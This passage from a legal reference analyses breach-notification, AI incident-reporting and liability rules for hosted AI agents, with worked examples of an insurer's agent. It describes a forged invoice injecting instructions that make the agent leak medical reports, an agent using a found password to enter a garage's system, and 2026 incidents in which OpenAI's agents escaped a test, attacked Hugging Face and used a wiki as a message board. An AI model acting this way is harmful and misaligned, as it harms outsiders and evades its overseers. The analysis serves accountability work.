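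It's unclear how far this reasoning extends beyond a corporate group. Twitter's Irish company could presumably influence its parent's procedures more easily than a mid-sized insurer can influence an AI company's. But an insurer that never asked how its provider reports breaches, or gave it no working contact address, would have a weak case for blaming the provider for a late notice.

HIPAA's notification deadline runs from discovery, meaning the first day a company knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. A provider's deadline can therefore start running while its alerts go unread. HIPAA also treats the supplier's knowledge as the customer's when the supplier is the customer's agent in the legal sense, a company acting under the customer's control. The US health department looks at whether the customer can give instructions while the work is under way. If the customer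 can only change the contract or sue, the supplier is probably independent. Most buyers of a hosted agent can instruct the software but have no say in how the provider's staff handle an alert, so the provider would usually be independent and the customer's deadline would run from the day the notice arrived.

A vendor's notice to its customers can take months. Hackers attacked Change Healthcare, which processes claims for much of the American health system, in February 2024, and the company began notifying its customers of the data breach that June. The health department told the affected hospitals and insurers that their 60-day notice period would not start until they had received the information they needed from Change Healthcare. This was fair to customers who did not yet have anything to report, but it made the timing of everyone's notices depend on how quickly one company investigated.

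California's amendment counts its 30 days from "discovery or notification" of the breach, so the owner's 30 days can start when a supplier reports it. When the agent is part of a finished application, the notice has to pass through another company. If the insurer used an agent inside Notion that ran on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic would tell Notion and Notion would tell the insurer. If each company took five days, the insurer would learn of the breach ten days after Anthropic did.

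### A leak of medical reports

Suppose that on Monday 2 November 2026 a forged invoice makes the insurer's agent send 40 claimants' medical reports to an attacker's website. The provider's software flags the web address on 5 November. Nobody looks at the alert until 10:00 on 12 November, when one of the provider's employees opens the session and sees the reports. The provider finishes its investigation and tells the insurer at 10:00 on Monday 16 November, giving it enough evidence to be certain at once.

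HIPAA doesn't cover a European motor insurer, so the table's last column is for a hypothetical American health insurer that used the same agent and suffered the same leak. The provider is an independent supplier in both columns.

| Notice | European insurer, GDPR | American health insurer, HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Provider to insurer | Without undue delay after 12 November | By 11 January 2027 |
| Insurer to regulator | By 10:00 on 19 November | By 1 March 2027, as fewer than 500 people are affected |
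| Insurer to claimants | Without undue delay after 16 November | By 15 January 2027 |
| Provider to claimants | No duty | No duty |

The provider would struggle to defend its last four days of delay under the GDPR. By 12 November it knew that medical reports had left, and it could have sent a short warning that day and the details later. The week before is harder to judge. European guidance allows a short investigation, but here an alert sat in a queue. Under HIPAA, a regulator might decide that a diligent provider would have opened the session on 5 November, which would move the provider's own deadline to 4 January.

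The American limits also allow a much slower sequence. If the provider waited until its last day, 11 January, to tell the insurer, the insurer would have until 12 March, 130 days after the leak, to tell the claimants. Because the insurer would have discovered this small breach in 2027, its report to the health department would not be due until 29 February 2028. But if the provider were the insurer's legal agent, the insurer would also have to tell the claimants by 11 January. A contract that gives the provider the full 60 days would therefore be dangerous for a customer whose provider is its agent.

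The European insurer has an earlier deadline than the one in the table. Under DORA, a financial firm must report a major technology incident to its supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If this leak counts as major, the first report is due by 10:00 on 17 November. The provider may have its own deadline under NIS2. If it counts as a cloud company and the leak is a significant incident, it would have to warn its national authority by 10:00 on 13 November, three days before it told the insurer.

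### Harm without personal data

Suppose the forged invoice only causes the agent to pay €450 to a fraudster. The insurer loses money, but this is probably not a personal data breach, because no outsider obtained or altered anyone's data. Even with a clear record of the hidden instructions, the provider may have no duty under breach law to tell the insurer about them. Likewise, if the agent misreads a €180 receipt as €18, the insurer may have no duty under breach law to tell the policyholder. DORA requires firms to tell clients about a major incident that affects their financial interests, but one mistaken claim is unlikely to qualify.

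The gap is wider when an agent breaks into another company's system. For example, while checking a repair bill, the agent might find a password on a public web page and use it to enter a garage's stock-control system. The garage has no contract with the insurer or the provider, and neither handles data on its behalf. If the system contains only part numbers and prices, none of the four laws in the first table clearly requires anyone to tell the garage. NIS2 concerns incidents that affect the provider's own services, which are working normally in this case.

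Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported agent attacks of 2026 exposed no personal data, and that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report them. Whether personal data was exposed is a poor test of whether a victim needs to know, because a garage that an agent has broken into has to change its password whatever the agent saw.

A contract between the provider and the insurer can fill part of the gap. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, advises companies to start writing AI incident response into their supplier agreements. The provider and the insurer could agree to report wrong payments to each other and to warn any outsider whose system the agent enters. But the garage wouldn't know about the promise and might not be able to enforce it.

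### Laws written for AI incidents

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since adopted their own reporting laws.

The EU's AI Act has three relevant articles, all of which depend on the term "serious incident". As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, the Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

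- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which companies have criticised.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 instead use the term "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three define the term identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, under further conditions.

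| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The system provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | With the high-risk rules |
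| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; for imminent danger to life, 24 hours to a suitable authority | In force |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developer | New York State | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
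| SB 315 | Frontier developer | Illinois | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting period in Article 73 starts only once the provider is aware of the harm and has established a link between the incident and its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider can then send an incomplete first report. For hosted agents, establishing the link could be slow if the insurer has evidence of the harm and the provider has the session record.

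Article 55 doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI does, and OpenAI has signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the code's deadlines as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Only Article 26(5) requires either company to tell the other about an incident, and that duty falls on the deployer. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, explains that the deployer tells the provider first because the provider can investigate the system. This order makes sense when the deployer sees the damage first. But a provider that hosts the agent may discover the problem first, and none of these reporting rules requires it to tell the deployer. A separate article of the AI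 Act requires a provider that corrects a high-risk system that breaks the Act's rules to inform deployers, where applicable. None of the six rules requires the reporting company to tell the victim.

Even Article 26(5) probably does not apply to the claims agent, because the agent is not high-risk. Article 55 could apply to the provider as the model's developer, and a leak of medical reports might count as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider would then report the leak to the AI Office, but the insurer could still learn nothing from that report.

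### The dispute over the laboratory incidents

The 2026 break-ins were the first real test of these laws, and experts disagree about whether the companies had to report even the most serious one. Arnold and Llerena consider only the fourth category of incident in the American state laws relevant to the Hugging Face attack, since the other three require physical injury or enormous damage. The fourth category applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

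OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions, but this may have been persistence rather than deception. The second condition is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to meet, because an intrusion that injured nobody and did limited financial damage falls far short of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not apply. They also find the conditions circular, because a government would often need the details in a report to decide whether the incident had to be reported. This is a serious flaw in laws meant to give governments information they don't have.

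In the EU, the first disagreement is over whether the AI Act's reporting rules cover unreleased models. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside those rules. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 applies to developers of models already on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI has said that the main model in the attack was an internal one it never released.

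The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it is an awkward fit for a laboratory test that escaped by accident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, disagrees with Küsters and considers the attack reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

The amount of harm is also in dispute. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack and no critical infrastructure failed, so it arguably produced none of the four results in the definition. Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but these are not binding. The Commission's reading suits Article 55 better, because the article exists to warn regulators about dangerous models, and a model that can break into a company's servers is dangerous even if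 it does little damage there. A court could still prefer the narrower text of the definition.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Accounts differ on whether it also reported that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. According to The Next Web, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in early September that a report on the wiki had arrived, but would not say when OpenAI sent it. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts that OpenAI filed a report but doubts that the law required one, since the wiki case doesn't obviously fit any of the four results.

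The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third case, involving the software registry RubyGems. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. Euractiv suggested that the company might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

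Without waiting for the dispute to end, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about their incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office made the requests because it found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

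On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Stanciuc also reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which might give the Commission a way around the research exemption. An investigation on that basis might lead to penalties for weak precautions without settling whether companies must report future break-ins.

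### The risk of too many notices

The obvious remedy is to require reports of more kinds of incident, including those that cause little harm. Critics object that this would overwhelm regulators with paperwork and distract engineers from stopping an attack. Broader requirements could also make companies less open. Laseter warns in Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that rules which unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed. The Commission's plan to limit GDPR reports to high-risk breaches would reduce the number of notices.

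The objection is right about alerts. If the provider in the earlier example, with a million sessions a month, had to report every alert, the authority would receive more than a hundred false reports for each real one. If the provider had to report only after the deployer's check, about 29 reports would remain. Even then, most of the real cases might be wrong payments of a few hundred euros, and an AI regulator has little reason to read those reports one by one.

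Arnold and Llerena propose several ways to reduce the burden. Most incidents could go into periodic reports, which companies could combine and anonymize. Only the few that need a rapid response would require immediate notice. If giving that notice would interfere with stopping an attack, a company could send a minimal notice first and the details later. The EU's code of practice already takes a similar approach. Hennis explains that its signatories consider near misses when they reassess their risks but report only serious incidents. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to report a doubtful case.

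A legal duty to report incidents may produce at least as much openness as voluntary reporting. Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose incidents attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A duty that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage.

The objection has much less force against notices to victims. When an agent enters one company's system, the provider only has to tell that company, which can change its passwords the same day. A false warning would waste some of the company's time, so the provider should first confirm from the session record that the agent got in, but it wouldn't need to finish its investigation or decide whether the incident was "serious". OpenAI had documented the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal 29 days before it told the agency that ran the portal. Telling the agency in August would have added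 one email to its workload.

Wider reporting duties would still miss incidents that nobody at the company notices. If the time limit for reporting starts only when a company actually knows about an incident, a company that rarely checks its logs will have few deadlines to meet. HIPAA's test of reasonable diligence reduces this advantage, because the time limit can start on the day a careful company would have discovered the incident.

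## Who answers for the harm

If an agent breaks into a garage's stock-control system, the garage may have a claim for the cost of repairs against the insurer, the provider or both, depending on the law that protects outsiders. The insurer and the provider then settle who bears the cost, mostly under their contract. The garage didn't sign that contract, so a limit on what the provider owes the insurer doesn't normally reduce what the provider owes the garage.

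### The contract between provider and deployer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, specifically make customers responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, for supervising those agents and for any payments the agents make. This clause covers "dots and related agentic features", which may not include every agent built on OpenAI's API, but the May 2025 version of OpenAI's general services agreement has the same account-wide rule as Anthropic's terms.

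Both providers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's costs if an outsider sues. It applies only to claims that the service infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. It wouldn't cover an insurer whose agent had paid the wrong person or entered a garage's computers.

Customers indemnify the provider in return. OpenAI's version is broad, covering outsiders' claims related to the customer's applications or content, including the model's output. If the garage sued OpenAI over the insurer's agent, OpenAI could try to make the insurer pay. Anthropic's version covers claims related to data the customer supplied or to prohibited uses, except to the extent that Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law caused the claim. A forged invoice from the insurer's mailbox might still count as data the insurer supplied.

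| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for agents' actions | Customer, through its account | Customer, through its account and a clause on agents |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Usual liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Beta services | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | No liability |
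| Session records | No promise in the main terms | ChatGPT Enterprise administrators "may be able to" access logging |
| Notice of harm by an agent | No promise in the main terms | No promise in the main terms |

The caps don't apply to indemnities, so the insurer could have unlimited liability for the garage's claim, while the provider's liability for a fault in its harness is capped.

The beta rule matters most for new products. The $1,000 limit is in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, and it appears to apply to Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic still lists as a beta. Suppose the insurer had paid €30,000 in fees over the year and a harness fault cost it €9,000. It could seek the whole amount under the usual cap but recover no more than $1,000 under the beta limit.

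Both agreements incorporate separate data-processing terms for personal data, and breach law already requires notice when such data leak. For other harm, the main terms don't require the provider to tell the customer about a misbehaving agent, although the customer must tell the provider about a compromised account. OpenAI promises that its services will materially match their documentation. If the documentation describes a trace of every tool call and the trace is incomplete, the customer might have a claim for breach of contract. That claim would be harder to make against Anthropic, which supplies its services "as is".

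OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, required a company seeking an indemnity to preserve and share the relevant customer content. The May 2025 agreement requires only reasonable cooperation. A large customer could negotiate better terms, since a signed order form overrides OpenAI's standard ones, but a mid-sized insurer may lack the bargaining power.

### Claims by outsiders

The deployer is usually the easiest company to sue, because the victim knows its name. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024, the airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. The airline denied liability for the chatbot's statement, and the tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88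 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website less than another. If the insurer's agent wrongly told a policyholder that the policy covered only €18 of a €180 loss, the insurer would probably be responsible for that statement too.

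AB 316 added a related rule to California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was at fault. The provider and the insurer could therefore each argue that the other was at fault, but not that the agent acted on its own.

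A third case concerns the vendor's liability. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination. US employment law also covers an employer's "agent" in the legal sense, and in July 2024 the court let part of the case continue on that basis. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) quotes the court's view that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

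The court in *Mobley v. Workday* has not made a final ruling on whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 it let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that in June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California law, which can make an employer's agent directly liable for its own discrimination.

OpenAI's services agreement states that OpenAI and its customer are not each other's legal agents. Chang argues that such a clause doesn't decide the matter, because courts examine how the relationship works in practice. An employer using Workday can't inspect its decision rules, but the employer can change the settings, override a rejection or cancel the contract. In Chang's view, that is enough control to make Workday the employer's agent.

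The same argument is weaker against a company that hosts general-purpose agents. Chang distinguishes vendors that take part in decisions from those that only supply a tool. Workday sold software for screening job applicants, whereas the insurer's own instructions turned a general model into a claims handler. The provider's model still assesses each claim, so it is more than a passive database. But the garage would need a different legal basis, because the Workday case relies on discrimination laws that expressly cover employers' agents.

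### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint treats poor monitoring as part of the wrongdoing. It accuses the company of testing its technology without the "safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect the public (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

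California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights shared by a community. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27. If a court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter more to OpenAI.

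In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The case is less than three weeks old, and the court has not ruled on the allegations.

Even if California wins, the suit would do little to settle how to divide liability under commercial hosting. OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and chose their task, so there was no separate deployer to share the blame. The suit could still establish that a company running agents has a duty to the public to monitor them, whatever its customers have agreed to.

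### Missing records and the burden of proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, has the most detailed rules on missing evidence. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not negligent. It expressly counts software as a product, and its recitals extend this to software supplied as a service.

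EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the new rules into national law. The rules cover products first supplied or used after 8 December 2026, so they probably don't cover the insurer's existing agent, unless a later change is large enough to make it a new product.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

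- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for professional purposes
- loss or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally

The garage can't use these rules to claim for its business computers. A policyholder who received €162 too little can't use them either, because that loss is purely financial. A leak of medical reports doesn't qualify by itself, but the GDPR gives people whose reports were leaked a separate right to compensation. They can claim from the insurer if it broke data-protection law, or from the provider if it broke a processor's duties or ignored the insurer's lawful instructions. A company involved in the breach can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible, which is difficult without a session record.

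The Directive would cover a case involving a slightly different agent. Suppose the insurer launches a new claims assistant under its own name in January 2027. Policyholders can connect a personal photo folder so the assistant can find pictures of damaged belongings. One policyholder does this, and the next day the folder is empty. By putting its name on the product, the insurer has probably become a manufacturer under the Directive, so the policyholder can sue it as well as the provider.

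The policyholder normally has to prove that the assistant was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it. But as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains, manufacturers usually know far more about how a product works than the people it harms. The Directive therefore helps claimants in three ways:

1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
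2. If the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
3. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

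The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose the insurer changed providers soon after the photos disappeared. Under its agreement, OpenAI must delete customer content within 30 days of the contract ending, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. Under the Directive, the policyholder has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The session record could therefore be deleted long before the claim arrives.

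The insurer can argue that a deleted record is not at its disposal, so it has not failed to disclose anything. The wording probably supports this, although national courts may be harsher if the insurer asked for the deletion or ignored a chance to save the record. The policyholder can still rely on the other presumptions. If the policyholder can show that the assistant emptied a folder it was only supposed to search, that is an obvious malfunction. Where proving this is excessively difficult, the third rule may help.

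The insurer then has to rebut the presumption without its best evidence. The record might have shown that the assistant never sent a delete command and that another program emptied the folder. Without that record, the insurer may have to pay for damage its product did not cause.

If it pays, the insurer can try to recover the money from the provider under national law. The Directive prevents companies from using a contract to limit what they owe the injured person, but this doesn't cover claims between the companies, so the provider could rely on its liability cap. The insurer would also have to show that the provider's software caused the loss, again without the record.

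| State of the session record | Policyholder's claim against the insurer | Insurer's claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer has a copy | The insurer must disclose it if ordered, and can use it as a defence | The insurer may be able to show which part failed |
| The provider has it and the insurer can download it | Probably at the insurer's disposal, so withholding it leads to a presumed defect | The insurer can still obtain the evidence |
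| The provider has deleted it | Other presumptions may apply, and the insurer has little to rebut them with | The insurer may be unable to prove the provider's fault |

The deletion therefore hurts the insurer twice and may protect the provider. It also hurts claimants who sue the provider directly, because a provider that deleted the record early may be better off than one that kept it and refused to disclose it. Providers still have some reason to keep records, since a complete record can clear them too.

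### Should the deployer or the provider pay?

The case for making deployers pay is that they choose the task and the permissions. The insurer decides whether its agent can pay €5 or €50,000, while the provider may charge about the same either way. The insurer also earns money from the claims business and can insure itself against mistakes. If providers had to cover every wrong payment, they would probably raise prices for everyone, including customers whose agents can only read documents. They might also insist on checking each customer's payment limits and reading more of its confidential sessions.

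The case for making providers pay is that they control the software and most of the evidence. One harness fault can affect thousands of deployers, none of which can repair it. If a fault cost 1,000 deployers €9,000 each, the total loss would be €9 million, but a provider whose liability was capped at $1,000 per deployer would owe at most $1 million. If testing that would have prevented the fault cost €3 million, it would be worthwhile overall but would cost the provider more than it saved in compensation. The provider might still do the testing for fear of losing customers, though customers can't easily leave over a fault they never hear about.

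The insurer's missing daily limit is a good test of the first position. The insurer could have prevented most of the €9,000 loss from the twenty wrong payments with one setting, and it knew better than the provider how much its agent should pay out in a day. If the provider had to refund the €9,000, the insurer would have less reason to set the limit properly. A safer default would have helped, but that is a weak reason to make the provider pay when the insurer could easily have changed the setting.

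When the harness is at fault, the provider should instead bear most of the loss. Suppose the connection fails briefly after the insurer's system has accepted twenty genuine payments of €450. The harness wrongly treats them as failed and sends all twenty again, so the insurer loses €9,000 through software it did not write and could not test. The insurer's payment code could have refused a second payment on the same claim, which might justify making it bear part of the loss. But only the provider can correct the fault for every deployer, and a $1,000 cap would leave the insurer with most of the loss.

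CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per activity would give the payment limit to the insurer and the harness to the provider. To apply it, however, somebody has to find out which of them failed. For the repeated payments, the insurer's own log shows only two identical requests for each claim. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model asked once and the harness sent the request twice.
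- The model asked twice for no good reason.
- The model asked twice because the insurer's instructions told it to retry unconfirmed payments.

The first two are faults in the provider's software, and the third is probably the insurer's mistake. The session record could show which one occurred, but if the provider has deleted that record, the insurer can't prove its case, even if the harness was to blame.

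Control of the evidence is therefore a good reason to shift the burden of proof. If a provider failed to keep a promised record, a court or arbitrator could presume that the provider's software caused the repeated payments unless the provider showed otherwise. That presumption wouldn't make the provider pay for the missing daily limit, because the insurer's own settings show that the insurer left it out.

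Under the Directive, when two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, so victims shouldn't have to wait for the companies to settle this argument. The company that pays can then pursue the other. The owner of the lost photos would not need to know whether the harness or the insurer's instructions had failed. The garage can't rely on this rule, so it may have to work out whose fault the break-in was before it can recover anything.

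## A proposed division of duties

The division of duties below is this reference's own proposal. No company, standards body or legislature has adopted it as a whole, although parts of it already exist in products, standards and laws. It keeps CoSAI's principle of one accountable party per activity and specifies who receives each record and how soon, which CoSAI's tables leave out. It covers recording, detecting and notifying. Contracts and courts would still determine who pays for harm, but better evidence would be available.

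### The rules and the evidence for them

The company that carries out an action should record it. Under full hosting, the provider records the agent's web requests, and the insurer records the payments. Each company directly observes only its own machines, so if it doesn't record an action, there may be no record anywhere. In 2023, for example, the Commerce Department needed a mailbox log that Microsoft had never collected.

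A single record is weak evidence if the software that went wrong also wrote the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm's agent log has valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, recorded four. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of them, whereas a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

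*Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that the party that receives an action should record it. The insurer's payment system already does this for payments. For web requests under full hosting, the receiver is usually an unrelated website, which has no reason to report to the insurer. The provider's network gateway should therefore log the destinations of these requests independently of the harness. This log still comes from the provider, so the insurer has to test it.

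The deployer should receive the session record by default, at no extra charge and in a form it can export. The State Department discovered the Exchange Online intrusion because it had paid for a log that most victims lacked, and nobody could buy the missing entries afterwards. Defaults matter as much as price, since audit data on OpenAI's developer platform exist only after the customer enables audit logging, and OpenAI does not guarantee how long it will keep them. OpenAI can already export agent traces in OpenTelemetry's format.

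The record should contain the text the agent received and produced, its tool calls and their results, any approvals, and the addresses it contacted. The provider should mark every gap and give the reason for it. Anthropic's *Reference* describes a placeholder that appears where the company's model policy withholds content, so readers at least know that something is missing.

The provider should watch for faults in its harness and for patterns across its customers, such as thirty insurers' agents contacting the same unfamiliar address, which no single insurer could see. The deployer should watch for breaches of its own business rules, such as a payment to a bank account that its fraud team has blocked, because the provider would not know about the block. Each should send the other any alert it cannot resolve, with the session number, the suspicious tool call and the reason for the alert.

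The provider should also warn the deployer before its own investigation ends. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited until it had finished its investigation and told the agency 29 days after documenting the intrusion. A first warning needs only the session number, what the agent appears to have done and the name of someone to call.

Finally, outsiders need someone to contact. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. A garage can't challenge an intrusion if it doesn't know whose agent was responsible, and Chocron and colleagues show that the garage and the model's vendor can't always find out on their own. The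 company whose network address the garage sees should therefore publish a contact address, trace reported visits and warn outsiders whose systems the agent has entered.

### The matrix

The evidence and time limit for each duty are the same under all four hosting arrangements.

| Duty | Evidence of performance | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record the agent loop | Numbered events, with gaps marked | As each event happens; keep for 180 days |
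| Record sandbox activity | Commands run, plus the gateway's list of destinations | As each event happens; keep for 180 days |
| Record business actions | Payment, mailbox and database logs with session numbers | As each action happens; keep for 180 days |
| Deliver the session record | Export log and results of test actions | 15 minutes after each event |
| Watch for harness faults | Test results for each software release | Monthly and after each release |
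| Watch for patterns across customers | List of alerts and their outcomes | Continuously; send unresolved alerts within 24 hours |
| Watch for breaches of business rules | Written rules, alerts and their outcomes | Daily; send unresolved alerts within 24 hours |
| Warn the deployer | Dated warnings and drill results | 24 hours after a person confirms harm |
| Warn outsiders and answer their reports | Public contact address and list of replies | Warn within 24 hours of confirming harm; answer reports within 72 hours |

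The accountable party depends on the hosting arrangement. Each entry in the next table lists the accountable party first and the supporting party second.

| Duty | Self-run agent | Split hosting | Full hosting | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the agent loop | Deployer; model developer | Provider; deployer | Provider; deployer | Vendor; provider behind it |
| Record sandbox activity | Deployer; sandbox supplier | Deployer; sandbox supplier | Provider; deployer | Vendor; provider behind it |
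| Record business actions | Deployer; tool supplier | Deployer; provider | Deployer; provider | Deployer; vendor |
| Deliver the session record | Deployer; model developer | Provider; deployer | Provider; deployer | Vendor; provider behind it |
| Watch for harness faults | Deployer; harness supplier | Provider; deployer | Provider; deployer | Vendor; provider behind it |
| Watch for patterns across customers | Model developer; deployer | Provider; deployer | Provider; deployer | Vendor; provider behind it |
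| Watch for breaches of business rules | Deployer; monitoring firm, if any | Deployer; provider | Deployer; provider | Deployer; vendor |
| Warn the deployer | Model developer; deployer | Provider; deployer | Provider; deployer | Vendor; provider behind it |
| Warn outsiders and answer their reports | Deployer; model developer | Deployer; provider | Provider; deployer | Vendor; provider behind it |

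The supporting party has a specific job in each case. For example, the provider attaches the session number to every payment request, so the insurer can match its payment log to the session record. The insurer keeps dated copies of its instructions and a working contact address for warnings. With a self-run agent, delivering the record only means copying it from the harness to an archive, but the model developer should add any safety flags it raised.

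A vendor that builds on another company's hosted service is that company's deployer, so the full-hosting column applies between the two. If the insurer used an agent inside Notion, Anthropic would owe the record to Notion, and Notion would owe it to the insurer.

Some of the time limits have precedents. The 180-day period follows the Cyber Safety Review Board's six-month minimum for keeping logs. The 24-hour limit for warnings matches the first deadline in the EU's NIS2 rules, which some providers probably have to meet anyway. Monthly testing follows CoSAI's recommendation to test the kill switches of highly autonomous agents every month or after each deployment.

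The other limits are judgements. Fifteen minutes is a realistic limit for delivering records because OpenAI and Anthropic already deliver many within minutes. Microsoft's entries can take 24 hours, which would leave time for dozens of wrong payments. The 24-hour limit for unresolved alerts is meant to stop them from sitting in a queue. It should apply even if nobody at the provider has opened the alert, unless the provider suspects the deployer itself. For answering an outsider, 72 hours seems reasonable because both a provider and a vendor may need to search.

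### A leak of claim files

In the earlier example, a forged invoice made the insurer's agent send 40 claimants' medical reports to an attacker's website on 2 November. The provider's software raised an alert on 5 November, but the insurer heard nothing until 16 November.

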